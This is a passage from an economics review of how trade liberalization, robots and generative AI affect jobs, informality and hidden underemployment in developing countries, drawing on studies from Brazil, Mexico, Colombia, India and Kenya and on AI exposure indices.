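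India began cutting tariffs in 1991, during a foreign exchange crisis. Topalova (2010), in *Factor Immobility and Regional Impacts of Trade Liberalization*, studied household poverty instead of jobs. Poverty fell nearly everywhere in the following years, but it fell more slowly in rural districts whose industries had lost the most protection. Few people moved to districts that were doing better. The effect was worst for the poorest households and in states where strict labor laws made it hard for workers to change industries, which is consistent with the Brazilian inspection results.

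In all of these countries, people mostly stayed where they were. Brazil's cane cutters did move, but they were seasonal migrants who already lived far from the fields. A factory worker with a house and relatives in a declining town has more to give up by moving.

### Robots in American factories

An industrial robot is a programmable machine, usually an arm, that can do different jobs such as welding, painting or packing. Robots installed in a rich country can take work from people in a poor one if companies bring production home or stop moving it abroad. They can also create work in the poor country. For example, an American factory that grows after automating may buy more parts from Mexico. In theory, either effect could be larger.

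Faber (2020), in *Robots and Reshoring*, measured how exposed Mexican local labor markets were to robots in Mexico and in the United States between 1990 and 2015. To measure exposure to American robots, Faber combined each market's export industries in 1990, the number of robots American factories in those industries later installed, and how much the United States relied on Mexican imports of the same goods. Because local conditions in Mexico might influence American companies' decisions to automate, Faber used robot numbers in other countries to predict adoption in the United States.

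American robots reduced growth in the employed share of the population by 0.43 percentage points over the period in an average local labor market, equivalent to about 270,000 jobs nationwide. Low-educated machine operators in factories lost the most. Exports and the number of exporting plants fell by similar proportions, which supports the view that the robots affected employment through trade.

Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler (2019), in *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?*, agree with Faber about Mexican exports but not about jobs. They found that between 2004 and 2014, one more American robot per thousand workers, about twice the actual increase, lowered growth in exports per worker to the United States by 6.7 percent. Overall wage employment did not fall, although factory jobs declined in areas whose tasks were easiest to automate. Faber covers a longer period and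 uses the export pattern of 1990, before robots could have affected it. Ripani, in *The Future of Work in Latin America and the Caribbean*, a summary for the Inter-American Development Bank, reports that Mexican employment rose. The loss of exports is fairly well established, but the effect on jobs is not.

Colombia provides a cleaner test because it had only 124 industrial robots of its own in 2016 and sends about a third of its exports to the United States. Using social security records, Kugler, Kugler and colleagues estimated in *U.S. Robots and their Impacts in the Tropics* (2020) that each new American robot eliminated about one formal job in Colombia. The United States added 70,000 robots between 2011 and 2016, which implies a loss of 63,000 to 100,000 jobs. Women, older workers and employees of small and medium-sized firms fared worst. Formal employment fell less where the informal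 sector was larger.

Five years later, three of the same economists reached a milder conclusion in *US Robots and their Impacts in Developing Countries* (Kugler, Kugler and Rodrigo 2025), which followed 2.9 million Colombians who had formal jobs in 2009. Those in industries highly exposed to US robots earned about 1.4 percent less over the next seven years than those in less exposed industries, but they did not spend fewer years in formal work. People who changed firms within their industry avoided the loss, while those who had to change industry or town lost most. Unlike in the earlier study, the effects were largest for high earners and people in large firms.

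The results may differ partly because the studies observe different people. If exporters respond to American robots mainly by not hiring, the losses fall on young entrants, whom a sample of people already employed in 2009 leaves out. But the 2020 paper also found more dismissals, while the 2025 paper found fewer workers leaving their jobs, so the two cannot be fully reconciled. The 2025 paper also finds that exports fell mainly in primary products, such as crops and minerals. Robots do not enable companies to move a coffee harvest home, which casts doubt on reshoring as the main explanation. The estimate of up to 100,000 lost jobs should be treated as an upper limit.

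### Robots at home

Between 2004 and 2016, the number of industrial robots grew from almost none to 2,000 in Argentina, from 200 to over 10,000 in Brazil and from 2,500 to 20,000 in Mexico. *The impact of Robots in Latin America* (Brambilla, César and colleagues, 2023) compared 91 cities and states in the three countries, using European robot adoption to predict local adoption.

Unemployment and informality fell less, or rose more, in places where robots spread faster. Robots mostly replaced formal jobs, partly because the firms that can afford them are large and hire most formal workers. Young people and those with a mid-level education were hurt most. Many moved to informal jobs or self-employment, which kept unemployment from rising further. The most educated workers were hardly affected.

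The estimates are suspiciously large, however. An additional 0.027 robots per thousand workers, the average annual increase, raised the unemployment rate by 0.10 points. In a workforce of a million, that is 27 robots and about 1,000 more unemployed people, or 37 per robot. Faber cites an American study in which each robot eliminated about six jobs. A Latin American robot is unlikely to replace six times as many workers as an American one. The estimates probably include the effects of other machines and changes that arrived in the same industries, which makes their size less credible than their direction.

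*Robots, Tools, and Jobs* (de Souza and Li, 2023) compares the effects of robots in Brazil with those of tools, defined as machines that complement workers. Robots reduced the jobs and wages of low-skilled operators, while tools increased them by about as much. How much workers in an automating country lose therefore depends on which machines its firms buy.

### Chinese competition and garment factories

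China installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Its goods compete with those of poorer countries in both their home and export markets. Brambilla and colleagues cite evidence that after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, its exports to Chile lowered the employment and wages of unskilled workers there and raised informality. That surge in imports came mostly from cheap Chinese labor. If machines keep Chinese prices low as wages rise, the pressure on other countries' factories could continue even though China is shedding factory workers.

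In their 2025 study of Colombia, Kugler and colleagues found that the estimated earnings loss from American robots shrank by about a third when they accounted for imports from China. Some of the loss first attributed to robots was apparently caused by Chinese competition.

The clothing industry has most often given poor countries their first factory jobs. In 2016 it was among the industries that used the fewest robots in Argentina, Brazil and Mexico. A robot can weld a car door by repeating the same movement on a rigid part, but cloth stretches and folds as a machine handles it. Tariff cuts have done more visible damage than robots. Clothing was among the industries that lost the most protection in Brazil, and in South Africa liberalization fell most heavily on textiles, where most of the workers are women.

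The best-known attempt to replace low-wage labor in a related industry was Adidas's two Speedfactories, shoe plants in Ansbach, Germany, and Atlanta. According to Faber, they made 500,000 pairs a year with about 160 employees, compared with more than 1,000 in a typical factory in Asia. A typical Asian factory may make many more shoes, so the figures do not measure how much labor the robots saved. Adidas closed both plants within a few years, but that was the failure of one design at the prices of the time, and robots have become more capable since.

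### What regional comparisons miss

Like the soy comparisons, these studies cannot detect effects common to every place. In the example at the start, informal work rose by 7 points in region A and 3 in region B. If a national boom had also lowered it by 10 points everywhere, it would have fallen by 3 points in A and 7 in B, and the estimated effect of the tariff cut would still be 4 points. Something similar happened in Argentina and Brazil, where informality fell while robots were spreading. It fell in the exposed districts too, but more slowly.

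The gap can also exaggerate a country's loss. If an investor closes a workshop with 100 jobs in region A and reopens it in region B, the gap between the regions widens by 200 jobs and the country loses none, though the people left in region A are no better off for that. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak's explanation for Brazil, that capital left the hard-hit regions for other places, implies that some of the widening there came from such moves.

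The comparison also leaves out the benefit of cheaper goods, because households in A and B both receive it. A household that spends a tenth of its budget on clothes gains about 2 percent in purchasing power when clothes become 20 percent cheaper. The gain is small compared with the loss of a formal job, but it reaches millions of households that lost nothing.

Imports can also be machines or materials that local firms need. *Import Competition, Foreign Inputs, and Labor Adjustment in a Developing Country* (Muñoz-Morales and Bonilla, 2022) separates the effects of these inputs from those of competing imports in Colombia after the country cut tariffs on American goods. Competing imports destroyed jobs by driving firms out of business, and cheaper foreign inputs created about as many. Among people without a college education, the new jobs were in services, where cheaper inputs had led new firms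 to open.

De Souza and Li built a model to add up such gains and losses across Brazil. They calculated that cheaper robots and tools over twenty years had reduced inequality in the labor market and made people better off on average. The result combines the effects of robots and tools, and the average does not show how dismissed machine operators fared.

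## Surveys of informal work and hidden underemployment

Many of the Brazilians who lost formal jobs after the tariff cuts eventually moved into informal work. But the census that recorded this doesn't show whether a street shoe repairer has customers all day or only two. To measure how much work informal workers have, economists have offered them other jobs, watched them at their stalls and followed them from one job to the next.

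### Hiring away a quarter of a village's workers

In rural Odisha, in eastern India, casual laborers find work a few days at a time, mostly with employers in or near their own village. Men in one set of villages had paid work on 18 percent of days but said they wanted it on about 60 percent. There may have been too few jobs, or the men may have been fairly content with their own plots and small businesses, which nearly nine in ten of them had.

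Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani (2021), in *Labor Rationing*, tested this by temporarily taking workers out of village labor markets. Between 2014 and 2018 they advertised factory jobs in 60 villages. The jobs lasted two to four weeks, were within daily commuting distance and paid at least the local wage. In 30 villages they hired about 24 percent of the male casual workforce, drawing names at random from those who signed up. In the other 30 they hired only one to five men.

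Suppose 20 men in a village want work on a given day and farmers need 8. If 4 men leave for factory jobs and the farmers still fill all 8 jobs at the old wage, the men who left were surplus, and each of the 16 who remain now has a better chance of a day's work. If everyone who wanted a job already had one, the farmers would have to pay more or hire fewer workers.

| Effect of the factory hiring on the village | Lean months | Busier months |
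|---|---|---|
| Daily wage | no clear change | +5.0% |
| Paid work in the village, all workers | no clear change | −22% |
| Paid work among applicants who stayed behind | +38% | no clear change |
| Self-employment among applicants who stayed behind | −24% | no clear change |

In lean months, at least a quarter of the labor that men offered went unhired. The wage estimate is precise enough to rule out an increase of more than about 2 percent. The effects disappeared once the factory jobs ended and the men came home.

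The last row of the table measures hidden unemployment. When paid jobs opened up, men left their own businesses to fill them, so at least 24 percent of their self-employment in lean months existed only because they could not find paid work. That estimate is imprecise, but using only the previous seven days, which people remember better, gives a much more precise estimate of 31 percent. Among farmers with little land, the share was 64 percent.

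The researchers recorded how people spent their days but not what they produced. They showed that the men preferred a wage to selling firewood, but not that the firewood was worthless, so they did not prove surplus labor in the strict sense. They also hired only men, because women there could not or would not travel outside the village for work, and they skipped the two busiest months, when labor is probably scarcest.

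The daily wage was about 250 rupees in both lean and busier months, even though there was far less work in the lean ones. Suppose layoffs elsewhere send 20 men back to a village that has 100 men and 15 paid jobs a day, roughly the lean-season rate in Odisha. If the wage doesn't change, each man's chance of a day's work falls from 15 to 12.5 percent. In the Harris–Todaro example, returning workers pushed down farm pay. Here they would take days of work from their neighbors, a loss that wage data would not show.

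### Why the usual survey question misses it

Standard labor force surveys record people as wanting work but unable to find it only on days when they did no work at all. A man who spent the day gathering firewood is therefore not counted as unemployed, even if he wanted a job. By this measure, the factory hiring had no detectable effect on unemployment in lean months.

Breza and colleagues therefore also asked, for every day without paid work, whether the person would have accepted a job at the usual village wage, whatever else he had been doing. Unemployment by this measure fell by 7.0 percentage points, close to the 5.4-point rise in paid work among the men who stayed behind. Countries that want to see early signs of displacement could add this question to their existing surveys at almost no cost.

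### Idle time in Kenyan businesses

The Odisha experiment covers villages where most paid work is casual. *Slack and Economic Development* (Walker, Shah and colleagues, 2024) covers shops, stalls and workshops, using a survey of 5,380 businesses in Siaya County, a poor rural area in western Kenya, and in four large markets in Nairobi. About 90 percent of the rural businesses and 76 percent of those in Nairobi had no workers besides the owner. At some businesses, the interviewers stayed nearby for an hour after the survey and discreetly noted whether anyone was working.

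| | Rural homesteads | Rural villages | Rural markets | Nairobi markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of observed time spent working | 39% | 48% | 62% | 85% |
| Could produce a tenth more at no extra cost | 31% | 29% | 40% | 3% |
| Customers per hour | 0.82 | 1.47 | 1.06 | 0.86 |

Interviews alone would have missed much of this. Owners in Nairobi and in the countryside reported using nearly the same share of their capacity, 63 and 61 percent. Workers' accounts of how they had spent an hour were unrelated to what the observers saw.

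Walker and colleagues trace the idle time to inputs that people cannot buy or use in small amounts. A shopkeeper who lives far from the market has to choose between a whole day there and a whole day on the farm, even if customers fill only half the day. Similarly, a village miller has to buy a whole mill. In Lewis's explanation, by contrast, traders crowd into the market because there are too many workers.

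When workers have idle time, customers can spend more without pushing prices up much. Suppose a village barber has time for 16 haircuts a day and sells 8. If four more people can now afford one, the barber serves them in idle time and has no reason to charge more while a nearby rival is also waiting for customers. Prices rise only when the barber's day is full. In Siaya, a charity gave households in some villages cash equal to about 15 percent of the local economy, and prices rose by only 0.2 percent on average. Walker and colleagues think the true figure may be somewhat higher, and their model gives 1.3 percent.

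The reverse case matters more for displacement. If layoffs in the nearest town reduce the barber's haircuts from 8 to 6, the barber's income falls by a quarter while the rent stays the same. If one of the people laid off then opens a second barbershop, a survey would record a new job, although the two barbers split the same 6 haircuts.

Extra demand cannot put every idle business to work. Across poor countries, firms that use little of their capacity also tend to be short of materials and electricity, according to *Firm Capacity Underutilization and the Measurement of Productivity*. A mill without power cannot grind more maize, however many customers it has. In Nairobi's busy markets, where only 3 percent of businesses could expand at no extra cost, more spending would probably push up prices sooner than in quieter ones.

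### Why firms stay informal

Economists explain informal firms in three ways, and each implies something different about what would bring them into the formal economy. In their research review *Informality*, Ulyssea, Bobba and colleagues (2025) report how many of Brazil's informal firms fit each explanation.

| Why the firm is informal | What should change that | Share of Brazil's informal firms |
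|---|---|---|
| Regulation keeps out an owner who could compete | Cheaper registration | 9.3% |
| The owner could survive as a formal firm but earns more by evading taxes and rules | More inspections | 41.9% |
| The firm is too unproductive to survive as a formal one | Better jobs for the owner elsewhere | 48.8% |

*Firms, Informality, and Development* (Ulyssea 2018) estimates the shares by fitting a model of firms' choices to Brazilian data rather than by asking owners which group they belonged to, so the estimates depend on the model's assumptions.

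*Informality and Development* (La Porta and Shleifer, 2014) favors the last explanation. In World Bank surveys of poorer countries, the average formal firm employed 126 people and the average informal firm 4. After subtracting materials and energy, output per worker in informal firms was about a fifth of that in formal firms. Workers in both had similar schooling, but 76 percent of formal firms had a manager with a college degree, compared with 7 percent of informal firms. The surveys cover workshops and small factories but leave out street vendors, who probably produce even less.

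Field experiments show that registration costs have little effect on whether firms register. In Sri Lanka, explaining the process and refunding the fees had no effect, but about half of the firms registered when researchers offered a payment worth two months of a typical firm's profits. In Belo Horizonte, Brazil, free registration and an accountant's help had no effect, while a visit from an inspector raised the chance of registering by 21 to 27 percentage points.

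The inspection result suggests that La Porta and Shleifer dismiss evasion too quickly, at least for Brazil, where the typical informal firm faces fewer obstacles than one in Madagascar. Registered firms also hire people off the books, and La Porta and Shleifer's surveys of informal firms do not count those workers. Ulyssea shows that informality among firms and informal hiring by registered firms can move in opposite directions. In Peru, tariff cuts drove some unregistered firms out of business, but registered firms cut costs by hiring more workers informally, and overall informality rose.

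Inspectors cannot easily tell someone evading the rules from someone with no other way to earn a living, and closing down the latter's business removes work that displaced people fall back on. Still, one model of Brazil in the review by Ulyssea and colleagues suggests that strict enforcement after a trade shock would leave people better off on average, because more workers would end up in productive firms, even though unemployment would be higher. Some informal workers, such as shoe menders, could still lose everything.

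### How often people change jobs

A displaced worker might use informal work as a stopgap before returning to a formal job. In *Labor Market Dynamics and Development*, Donovan, Lu and Schoellman (2023) measured how common such moves are, using surveys from 49 countries that interview the same people several times. People in poorer countries find and lose jobs more often. In an earlier version covering 42 countries, they estimated the rates at two to three times those in the richest countries (2020).

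That gap is easier to see over a year. If 5 percent of workers leave employment every quarter, about 19 percent will have left at least once by the end of the year. At 15 percent a quarter, it is 48 percent. An annual survey would miss many of these spells without work, because some people would have found something else by the next survey.

In rich countries, frequent job changes often help workers reach better pay. Donovan and colleagues describe a "slippery job ladder" in poorer countries, where people keep moving in and out of marginal work without reaching better jobs or staying in them.

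*Formal Labor Market Dynamics and Development* (2026) uses records that link workers to employers in eight countries, from Kenya to Chile. Richer countries have more formal workers because more people get into formal jobs, not because they stay in them longer. Workers there hold more formal jobs over time and wait less between them. The high turnover in poor countries is therefore mostly in casual and informal work, while formal jobs are hard to get into. A clerk in a poor country who loses a formal job should expect to wait longer for the next one than a clerk in a richer country, however many odd jobs are available.

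Informal firms seldom become formal. La Porta and Shleifer found that 91 percent of registered firms had been registered from the start. *Learning in the Shadows* (Guo and Lagos Mondragon, 2025) finds that a large share of Brazil's high-income entrepreneurs run informal businesses and that these owners are more likely than others to formalize later.

According to research that Ulyssea and colleagues review, an informal employee in Brazil would give up 18.7 percent of earnings on average to have the same job made formal. Pensions, severance pay and other insurance account for only 38 percent of that amount. The rest comes from greater job stability and better prospects of finding the next job. Comparing pay before and after a layoff therefore understates what a worker loses by moving to informal work.

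### Informal work in cities

Migration to cities gives some idea of how a wave of displaced workers would affect other workers. People arriving from the countryside do find informal work, but in the short run they lower informal pay and take some formal jobs from residents, while formal pay hardly changes. Venezuelan refugees had much the same effect in Colombia.

Outcomes can be better in the long run. Over a decade, Brazilian cities that took in more people fleeing drought gained formal firms and jobs, and informality fell, though less so where formal wages were slow to adjust. This is only partly reassuring about AI, because migrants give firms more workers to hire, while software that replaces clerks reduces the number of workers firms need.

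Street trade can be a crowded fallback. The four Nairobi markets had an average of 519 food vendors each. Traders there looked busy to observers but served fewer than one customer an hour, so much of their activity was probably not selling. Their sales were nearly five times those of the average rural business, which helps explain why people keep coming to trade there.

Motorcycle taxis are the most common transport business in the Kenyan survey. Transport businesses served about 0.7 customers an hour and took in roughly 6,000 dollars a year, adjusted for local prices and before fuel and repairs. Their vehicles and equipment were worth about 17 percent of annual revenue, so someone with a little severance pay could start one.

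Ride-hailing and delivery apps can reduce the time riders spend waiting, and Walker and colleagues suggest that better online coordination would reduce sellers' idle time too. But who benefits depends on how easily newcomers can join. Suppose 100 riders each make 6 trips a day, and an app raises the total from 600 trips to 900, or 9 per rider. If newcomers sign up until there are 150 riders, each rider is back to 6 trips and also pays the app's commission. The city has 50 more people at work, but the original riders earn no more than before.

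Breza and colleagues warn that app-based work, like self-employment, can hide people who would rather have a wage job. Asking riders whether they would take a job at the going wage today would help identify these workers.

Educated young people may avoid informal work and wait for a government job. Suppose informal work pays 40 a month and a government job pays 120 for thirty years. Studying full time for the entrance exam raises a graduate's chance of getting the job this year from 5 to 15 percent. With future pay discounted at 10 percent a year, the job is worth about 9,000 more than informal work, so the extra chance is worth about 900, compared with the 480 in informal earnings the graduate gives up that year. A graduate whose parents can pay for food and rent gains by continuing to study, but a poorer one cannot afford to. Unemployment can therefore be high among the educated in a city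 where the poor all seem to be working.

If AI halved the number of posts, the extra chance of getting one would be worth only about 450, and studying would no longer be worthwhile. Graduates would give up the exam and look for informal work alongside the dismissed clerks. Unemployment could even fall while this happened.

### Brazil's fall in informality

Informality can shrink quickly, as it did in Brazil. In the country's six largest metropolitan areas, the informal share of employees fell from 28.1 percent in 2003 to 17.3 percent in 2012, even though the minimum wage rose by 61 percent in real terms, which would normally push employers to hire off the books. *Workforce Composition, Productivity, and Labor Regulations in a Compensating Differentials Theory* (Haanwinckel and Soares, 2020) presents a model that accounts for 57 percent of the fall.

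The model's results change greatly when one of the causes is left out.

| Simulated change, 2003 to 2012 | Informal share, in points |
|---|---|
| With everything that changed | −6.0 |
| Without the rise in skilled workers | +3.4 |
| Without general productivity growth | −1.5 |
| Without more inspections | −4.7 |
| Without the higher minimum wage | −8.4 |

The share of skilled workers rose from 52.7 to 64.8 percent as people with more schooling entered the workforce. Formal firms rely more on skilled workers than informal firms do, so the larger supply helped formal firms grow. As they grew, they also needed more workers with little schooling, whose wages rose. As a result, the minimum wage constrained employers less.

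Schooling alone does not explain the decline in informality. Without productivity growth, three quarters of the simulated decline disappears, and these were years of strong growth in Brazil. The study also leaves out the self-employed and domestic workers, so its figures exclude anyone who lost a job and opened a stall. Haanwinckel and Soares found that formality rose with average schooling across local labor markets, even among people with the same education, but they acknowledge that this does not prove schooling was the cause.

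Workers in Vietnam also moved from informal businesses to more productive formal firms when the United States cut tariffs on Vietnamese goods, according to a study that Ulyssea and colleagues review. In both countries, informal workers took formal jobs when formal firms wanted to hire them. This is evidence against the idea that most were unsuited to formal work.

Brazil's experience also suggests how AI could hurt people who never used a computer at work. Formal firms there grew by hiring educated staff and then took on less-educated workers alongside them. If software does the educated workers' tasks and firms do not expand enough to make up for it, a young person with more schooling has less reason to expect a formal job. Less-educated workers could lose out too if firms no longer need them once software does the office work. Montes-Rojas and colleagues' model of AI and informality cannot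 show whether this would happen, because it has only one kind of worker.

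## Estimates of which jobs AI could do

Economists use exposure scores to estimate how many wage jobs AI could take over. A score is an estimate of how much an occupation's tasks overlap with what AI can do. It is not a forecast of job loss, because software that could do a clerk's work may only make the clerk faster, or the employer may never buy it.

### From tasks to a national figure

One of the newest scores comes from the ILO and NASK, a Polish research institute. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026), in *Disruption without Dividend*, apply it to 135 countries. It starts from nearly 30,000 tasks in Poland's official list of occupations. To rate how far generative AI could do each task, the researchers combined a survey of 1,640 workers with expert review and AI modeling. They then work out each occupation's average score and how much its tasks differ:

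$$\mu_o = \frac{1}{n_o}\sum_t a_{ot}, \qquad \sigma_o = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_o}\sum_t (a_{ot}-\mu_o)^2}$$

Here *a* is the score of task *t* in occupation *o*, from 0 to 1, and *n* is the number of tasks. The mean is *μ*, and *σ* is the standard deviation, or spread, of the scores. (It is unrelated to the elasticity *σ* in the economic models.) Suppose two jobs have four tasks each:

| Occupation | Task scores | Mean | Spread |
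|---|---|---|---|
| Data-entry clerk | 0.65, 0.60, 0.60, 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Clinic receptionist | 1.00, 0.90, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.37 |

Software is about equally good at everything the clerk does, so a modest improvement could let it do the whole job. The receptionist could leave the reminder letters and records to software but would still have patients to deal with. The index therefore sorts exposed occupations into four gradients, from gradient 1 (low mean, wide spread) to gradient 4 (highest mean, narrow spread). Gmyrek and colleagues treat gradients 1 and 2 as jobs that AI would mostly augment, and gradients 3 and 4 as jobs at risk of automation.

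The last step uses labor force surveys, which record each person's occupation under an international code. A country's exposure is

$$E_c = \sum_o s_{oc}\,G_o$$

where *s* is the share of country *c*'s workers in occupation *o*, and *G* is 1 if the occupation is exposed and 0 if it is not. *G* is the same for every country, so countries differ only in how many people they have in each occupation.

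Gmyrek and colleagues had records of individual workers for 50 countries. For the others, they used coarser published tables and filled in the missing detail from a similar country. China is not in the sample, so the results for upper-middle-income countries cover less than a third of that group's workers. Demombynes, Langbein and Weber (2025) explain in *The Exposure of Workers to Artificial Intelligence in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* that the level of detail matters. The most detailed codes separate 572 occupations, and the next coarser version they considered has only 49.

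Eloundou and colleagues asked whether a language model could help someone do a task equally well in less than half the time. Felten, Raj and Seamans scored jobs by comparing AI applications, such as image recognition, with the abilities that O*NET, an American occupational database, lists for each job. Demombynes and colleagues put these scores on a scale from 0 to 100 and applied them to surveys from 25 countries. Dancers score 0, bus drivers about 50 and financial managers 100. The average worker scores 62 in the United States and 37 in low-income countries. The scores only rank occupations, so a score of 50 does not mean that AI could do half of a bus driver's work.

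The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) compares six such measures and finds correlations between 0.55 and 0.91. The measures rank occupations by exposure in largely similar ways, but they differ in how many workers they count as exposed. Gmyrek and colleagues put the share at about 15 percent in low-income countries and 32 percent in high-income ones. An International Monetary Fund study that Demombynes and colleagues cite gives 26 and 60 percent. Much of that gap comes from how exposed a job must be before researchers count it.

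### Separating automation from augmentation

The spread of task scores can help show which jobs AI would replace. Pizzinelli and colleagues instead gave each occupation a second score for complementarity, meaning how likely people are to remain essential to the work. The score draws on O*NET's descriptions of a job's social, ethical and physical setting and the skill it requires. A doctor and a call center agent may both work mostly with language, but patients and courts hold a doctor responsible for a diagnosis.

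The World Bank blog post *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia* uses both scores. An occupation counts as exposed if its exposure score is above the median for all occupations. If its complementarity score is also above the median, AI is more likely to help the worker. Teachers, doctors and lawyers are in this group, while secretaries, call center agents and application programmers are exposed but have low complementarity.

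A cutoff at the median classifies about half of all occupations as exposed, however capable AI is. The share would stay the same even if a new model could do twice as many tasks. The method can show which jobs in a country are more at risk than others, but not how the risk grows.

### Jobs at risk and jobs that could gain

The World Development Report and Gmyrek and colleagues both use the ILO–NASK scores, so their figures are not independent evidence for each other. The World Bank (2026) gave the main results when it released the report in August. The last row of the table is the second row divided by the first.

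| | Developing countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs at risk of automation by generative AI | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Jobs that AI could make more productive | 16.2% | 18.7% |
| Jobs that could gain for each job at risk | 3.6 | 1.3 |

In a developing country with 20 million workers, these averages would mean 900,000 jobs at risk from AI and 3.2 million that could benefit from it. This is why the World Bank is optimistic about developing countries, which have fewer clerks to replace than richer countries but almost as large a share of jobs that AI could help with.

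In the 16 Latin American and African countries where Gmyrek and colleagues could compare incomes, the exposed occupations below the median income were all in gradient 1, including drivers, sales workers, craft workers and some laborers. In low-income countries, shops and other trade account for the largest share of exposed jobs. Better advertisements or stock records make a shopkeeper more productive only if more customers come, and Walker and colleagues found that people in rural Kenyan businesses spent much of the day idle. AI can help one shop take customers from another without raising their combined sales. It would help shops as a group more if it lowered costs or brought in buyers from elsewhere.

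The jobs at risk are mostly clerical and include some professional work, such as finance. Among people with the same education, exposure differs little between rich and poor countries. Gmyrek and colleagues find that 32.5 percent of college graduates in low-income countries hold exposed jobs, compared with 37.7 percent in high-income ones. Low-income countries have far fewer graduates, however.

Women and young people are more likely to hold jobs at risk. In upper-middle-income countries, generative AI could automate the jobs of about 10 percent of women and 6 percent of men. Among workers aged 16 to 35 the share is 10.4 percent, compared with 4.3 percent among those aged 56 to 65. In low-income countries the share is below 3 percent for both sexes.

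Gmyrek and colleagues worry less about the few clerks now working in poorer countries than about the clerical jobs that may never be created there. Office work helped bring women into paid employment in countries that are now rich, and it gave many young people a first job. They call the loss of this route into work a "white-collar bypass" and compare it to premature deindustrialization. Liu's model of premature de-professionalization makes a similar prediction for high-skill services. Estimates that only count existing jobs cannot measure either effect.

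### Internet access

Gmyrek and colleagues also checked how many people in exposed jobs have internet access, in 49 countries with 43 percent of the world's workers. In Mali, 12 percent of workers are in exposed jobs, but only a tenth of those are online, or 1.2 percent of all workers. Nearly all shop assistants in Poland have internet access, compared with 4.3 percent in Guinea-Bissau.

People whose jobs AI could automate are much more likely to be online. In low-income countries, 13.2 percent of graduates hold such jobs, and 72 percent of those graduates are online. The researchers conclude that the disruption may reach poor countries before the benefits do.

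Lack of internet access is concentrated in the poorest countries. Across the whole sample, 441.8 million jobs could gain from AI, and people without internet access hold 66.9 million of them, or 15 percent. The data for Mali and Guinea-Bissau are from 2021, so more people there are probably online now. For 18 countries, a statistical model had to predict who was connected, and it was right about 83 percent of the time where the researchers could check it.

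Estimates also depend heavily on how a study defines access. In Latin America, an earlier study by the ILO and the World Bank estimated that up to half of the jobs that could gain from AI, some 17 million, lack the digital infrastructure to do so. That study looked at digital technology at work, while the newer one uses internet access in general, often at home. A driver with a smartphone counts as connected in the newer study but might not in the earlier one.

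Home internet access is a better indicator of who could gain from AI than of who could lose from it. A self-employed tailor needs a connection to use AI, but a bank can automate a clerk's work whether or not the clerk is online at home. Most people in at-risk jobs have internet access at home, which mainly suggests that their workplaces are digital enough for automation.

### Why the earnings share matters to informal workers

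An estimated 22 percent of jobs in South Asia are exposed to AI, but they account for 42 percent of wage earnings, so counting jobs alone can be misleading. If both figures covered the same workers, the average exposed job would pay about 2.6 times as much as the average unexposed one. That ratio is rough because many South Asians are self-employed and earn no wage.

About 70 percent of the exposed jobs, or 15 percent of all jobs, are in occupations with high complementarity with AI. The remaining exposed jobs, 7 percent of all jobs, are at greater risk of displacement. Nepal has the lowest exposure, and Bhutan and Sri Lanka have the highest.

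People in exposed jobs buy tea, haircuts and rides from informal workers. Suppose a town has 1,000 workers who earn 100 each on average.

- The 220 in exposed jobs earn 42 percent of the total, or about 191 each.
- The 500 informal workers earn 50 each, and their income is the quarter of their budgets that all households spend on informal goods and services.

Now 20 exposed jobs disappear, and the people who held them start selling informally. If spending stayed the same, 520 people would share it and earn 48 each. But the lost salaries reduce spending, and the sellers then spend less with each other too. Average informal pay falls to 45.6, a drop of almost 9 percent after a loss of only 2 percent of jobs.

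This is close to a worst case, because it assumes that all the employers' savings leave the town. Well-paid households may also spend less than a quarter of their income on informal goods, since they shop more in supermarkets and buy more imports.

Augmentation could offset some of these losses. If AI raised the pay of the 150 people in complementary jobs by 10 percent, and they earned the same as other exposed workers, the extra income would replace 15 of the 20 lost salaries. So whether the informal economy gains or loses depends partly on whether better-paid workers receive the gains from AI, which cannot be predicted from exposure scores.

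Other data also suggest that exposed work matters more than its share of jobs implies. According to the World Bank, information technology, finance and professional services provided 2 percent of jobs in Kenya but 19 percent of growth between 2006 and 2019. In Senegal, Gmyrek and colleagues find that 30 percent of workers in the richest fifth of households are in exposed jobs, compared with 6 percent in the poorest fifth.

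### Latin America and formal jobs

The earlier study of Latin America and the Caribbean gives ranges, partly because exposure rises with a country's income.

| Latin America and the Caribbean | Share of jobs |
|---|---|
| Exposed to generative AI in some way | 30–40% |
| At risk of automation | 2–5% |
| Could become more productive | 8–12% |
| Could go either way | 13–22% |

The largest category consists of jobs whose future the researchers could not predict. The newer ILO index sorts occupations into gradients to eliminate this category. This makes the results easier to use, but the future of those jobs is just as uncertain, and the World Bank's estimates of 4.5 and 16.2 percent are less precise than they look.

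Exposed jobs in the region are more likely than others to be formal, urban and well paid. About half of Latin American workers are informal, so if all the jobs at risk were formal, losing 2 to 5 percent of all jobs would mean losing 4 to 10 percent of formal ones. In a country where one worker in ten has a formal job, losing 2 percent of all jobs could mean losing a fifth of formal ones. These are upper limits, because some of the jobs at risk are informal. Still, a small percentage loss in total jobs can mean a much larger percentage loss in jobs with pensions and severance pay.

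### What the scores leave out

A secretary in Lima gets the same exposure score as one in Chicago, although they may do quite different work. Gmyrek and colleagues looked for such differences in skills surveys from 46 countries, which ask people what they do at work. Within the same occupation, workers in poorer countries used computers less and did less analytical and more manual work. When the researchers recalculated exposure from these tasks, Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka fell in the ranking, while Japan and Singapore rose. They conclude that standard scores overstate exposure in poorer countries, and Demombynes and colleagues expect American task lists to produce the same bias.

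The direction of the bias is plausible, but its size is uncertain. The surveys of poorer countries date from 2012 to 2016 and cover only cities. Many people did not answer the questions about tasks, so the researchers inferred most tasks from whether people used a computer at work. The adjustment therefore depends largely on how common computers were at work about ten years ago. A job that involves little analysis may also be easier to automate once its paperwork is digital. Gmyrek and colleagues did not reclassify any occupations, so there is no corrected version of the 4.5 percent figure.

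Scores also become outdated quickly. UN News (2025) reported the finding behind the ILO–NASK index that few jobs consist only of tasks AI could automate, but that finding was about the AI of the time. Since then, as the World Bank notes, AI has gone from generating content to carrying out complex tasks autonomously, and AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This weakens the argument that a wide spread of task scores protects a job. The receptionist in the example is safer than the clerk partly because someone has to connect the letters, records and appointments, and agents are increasingly able to do that.

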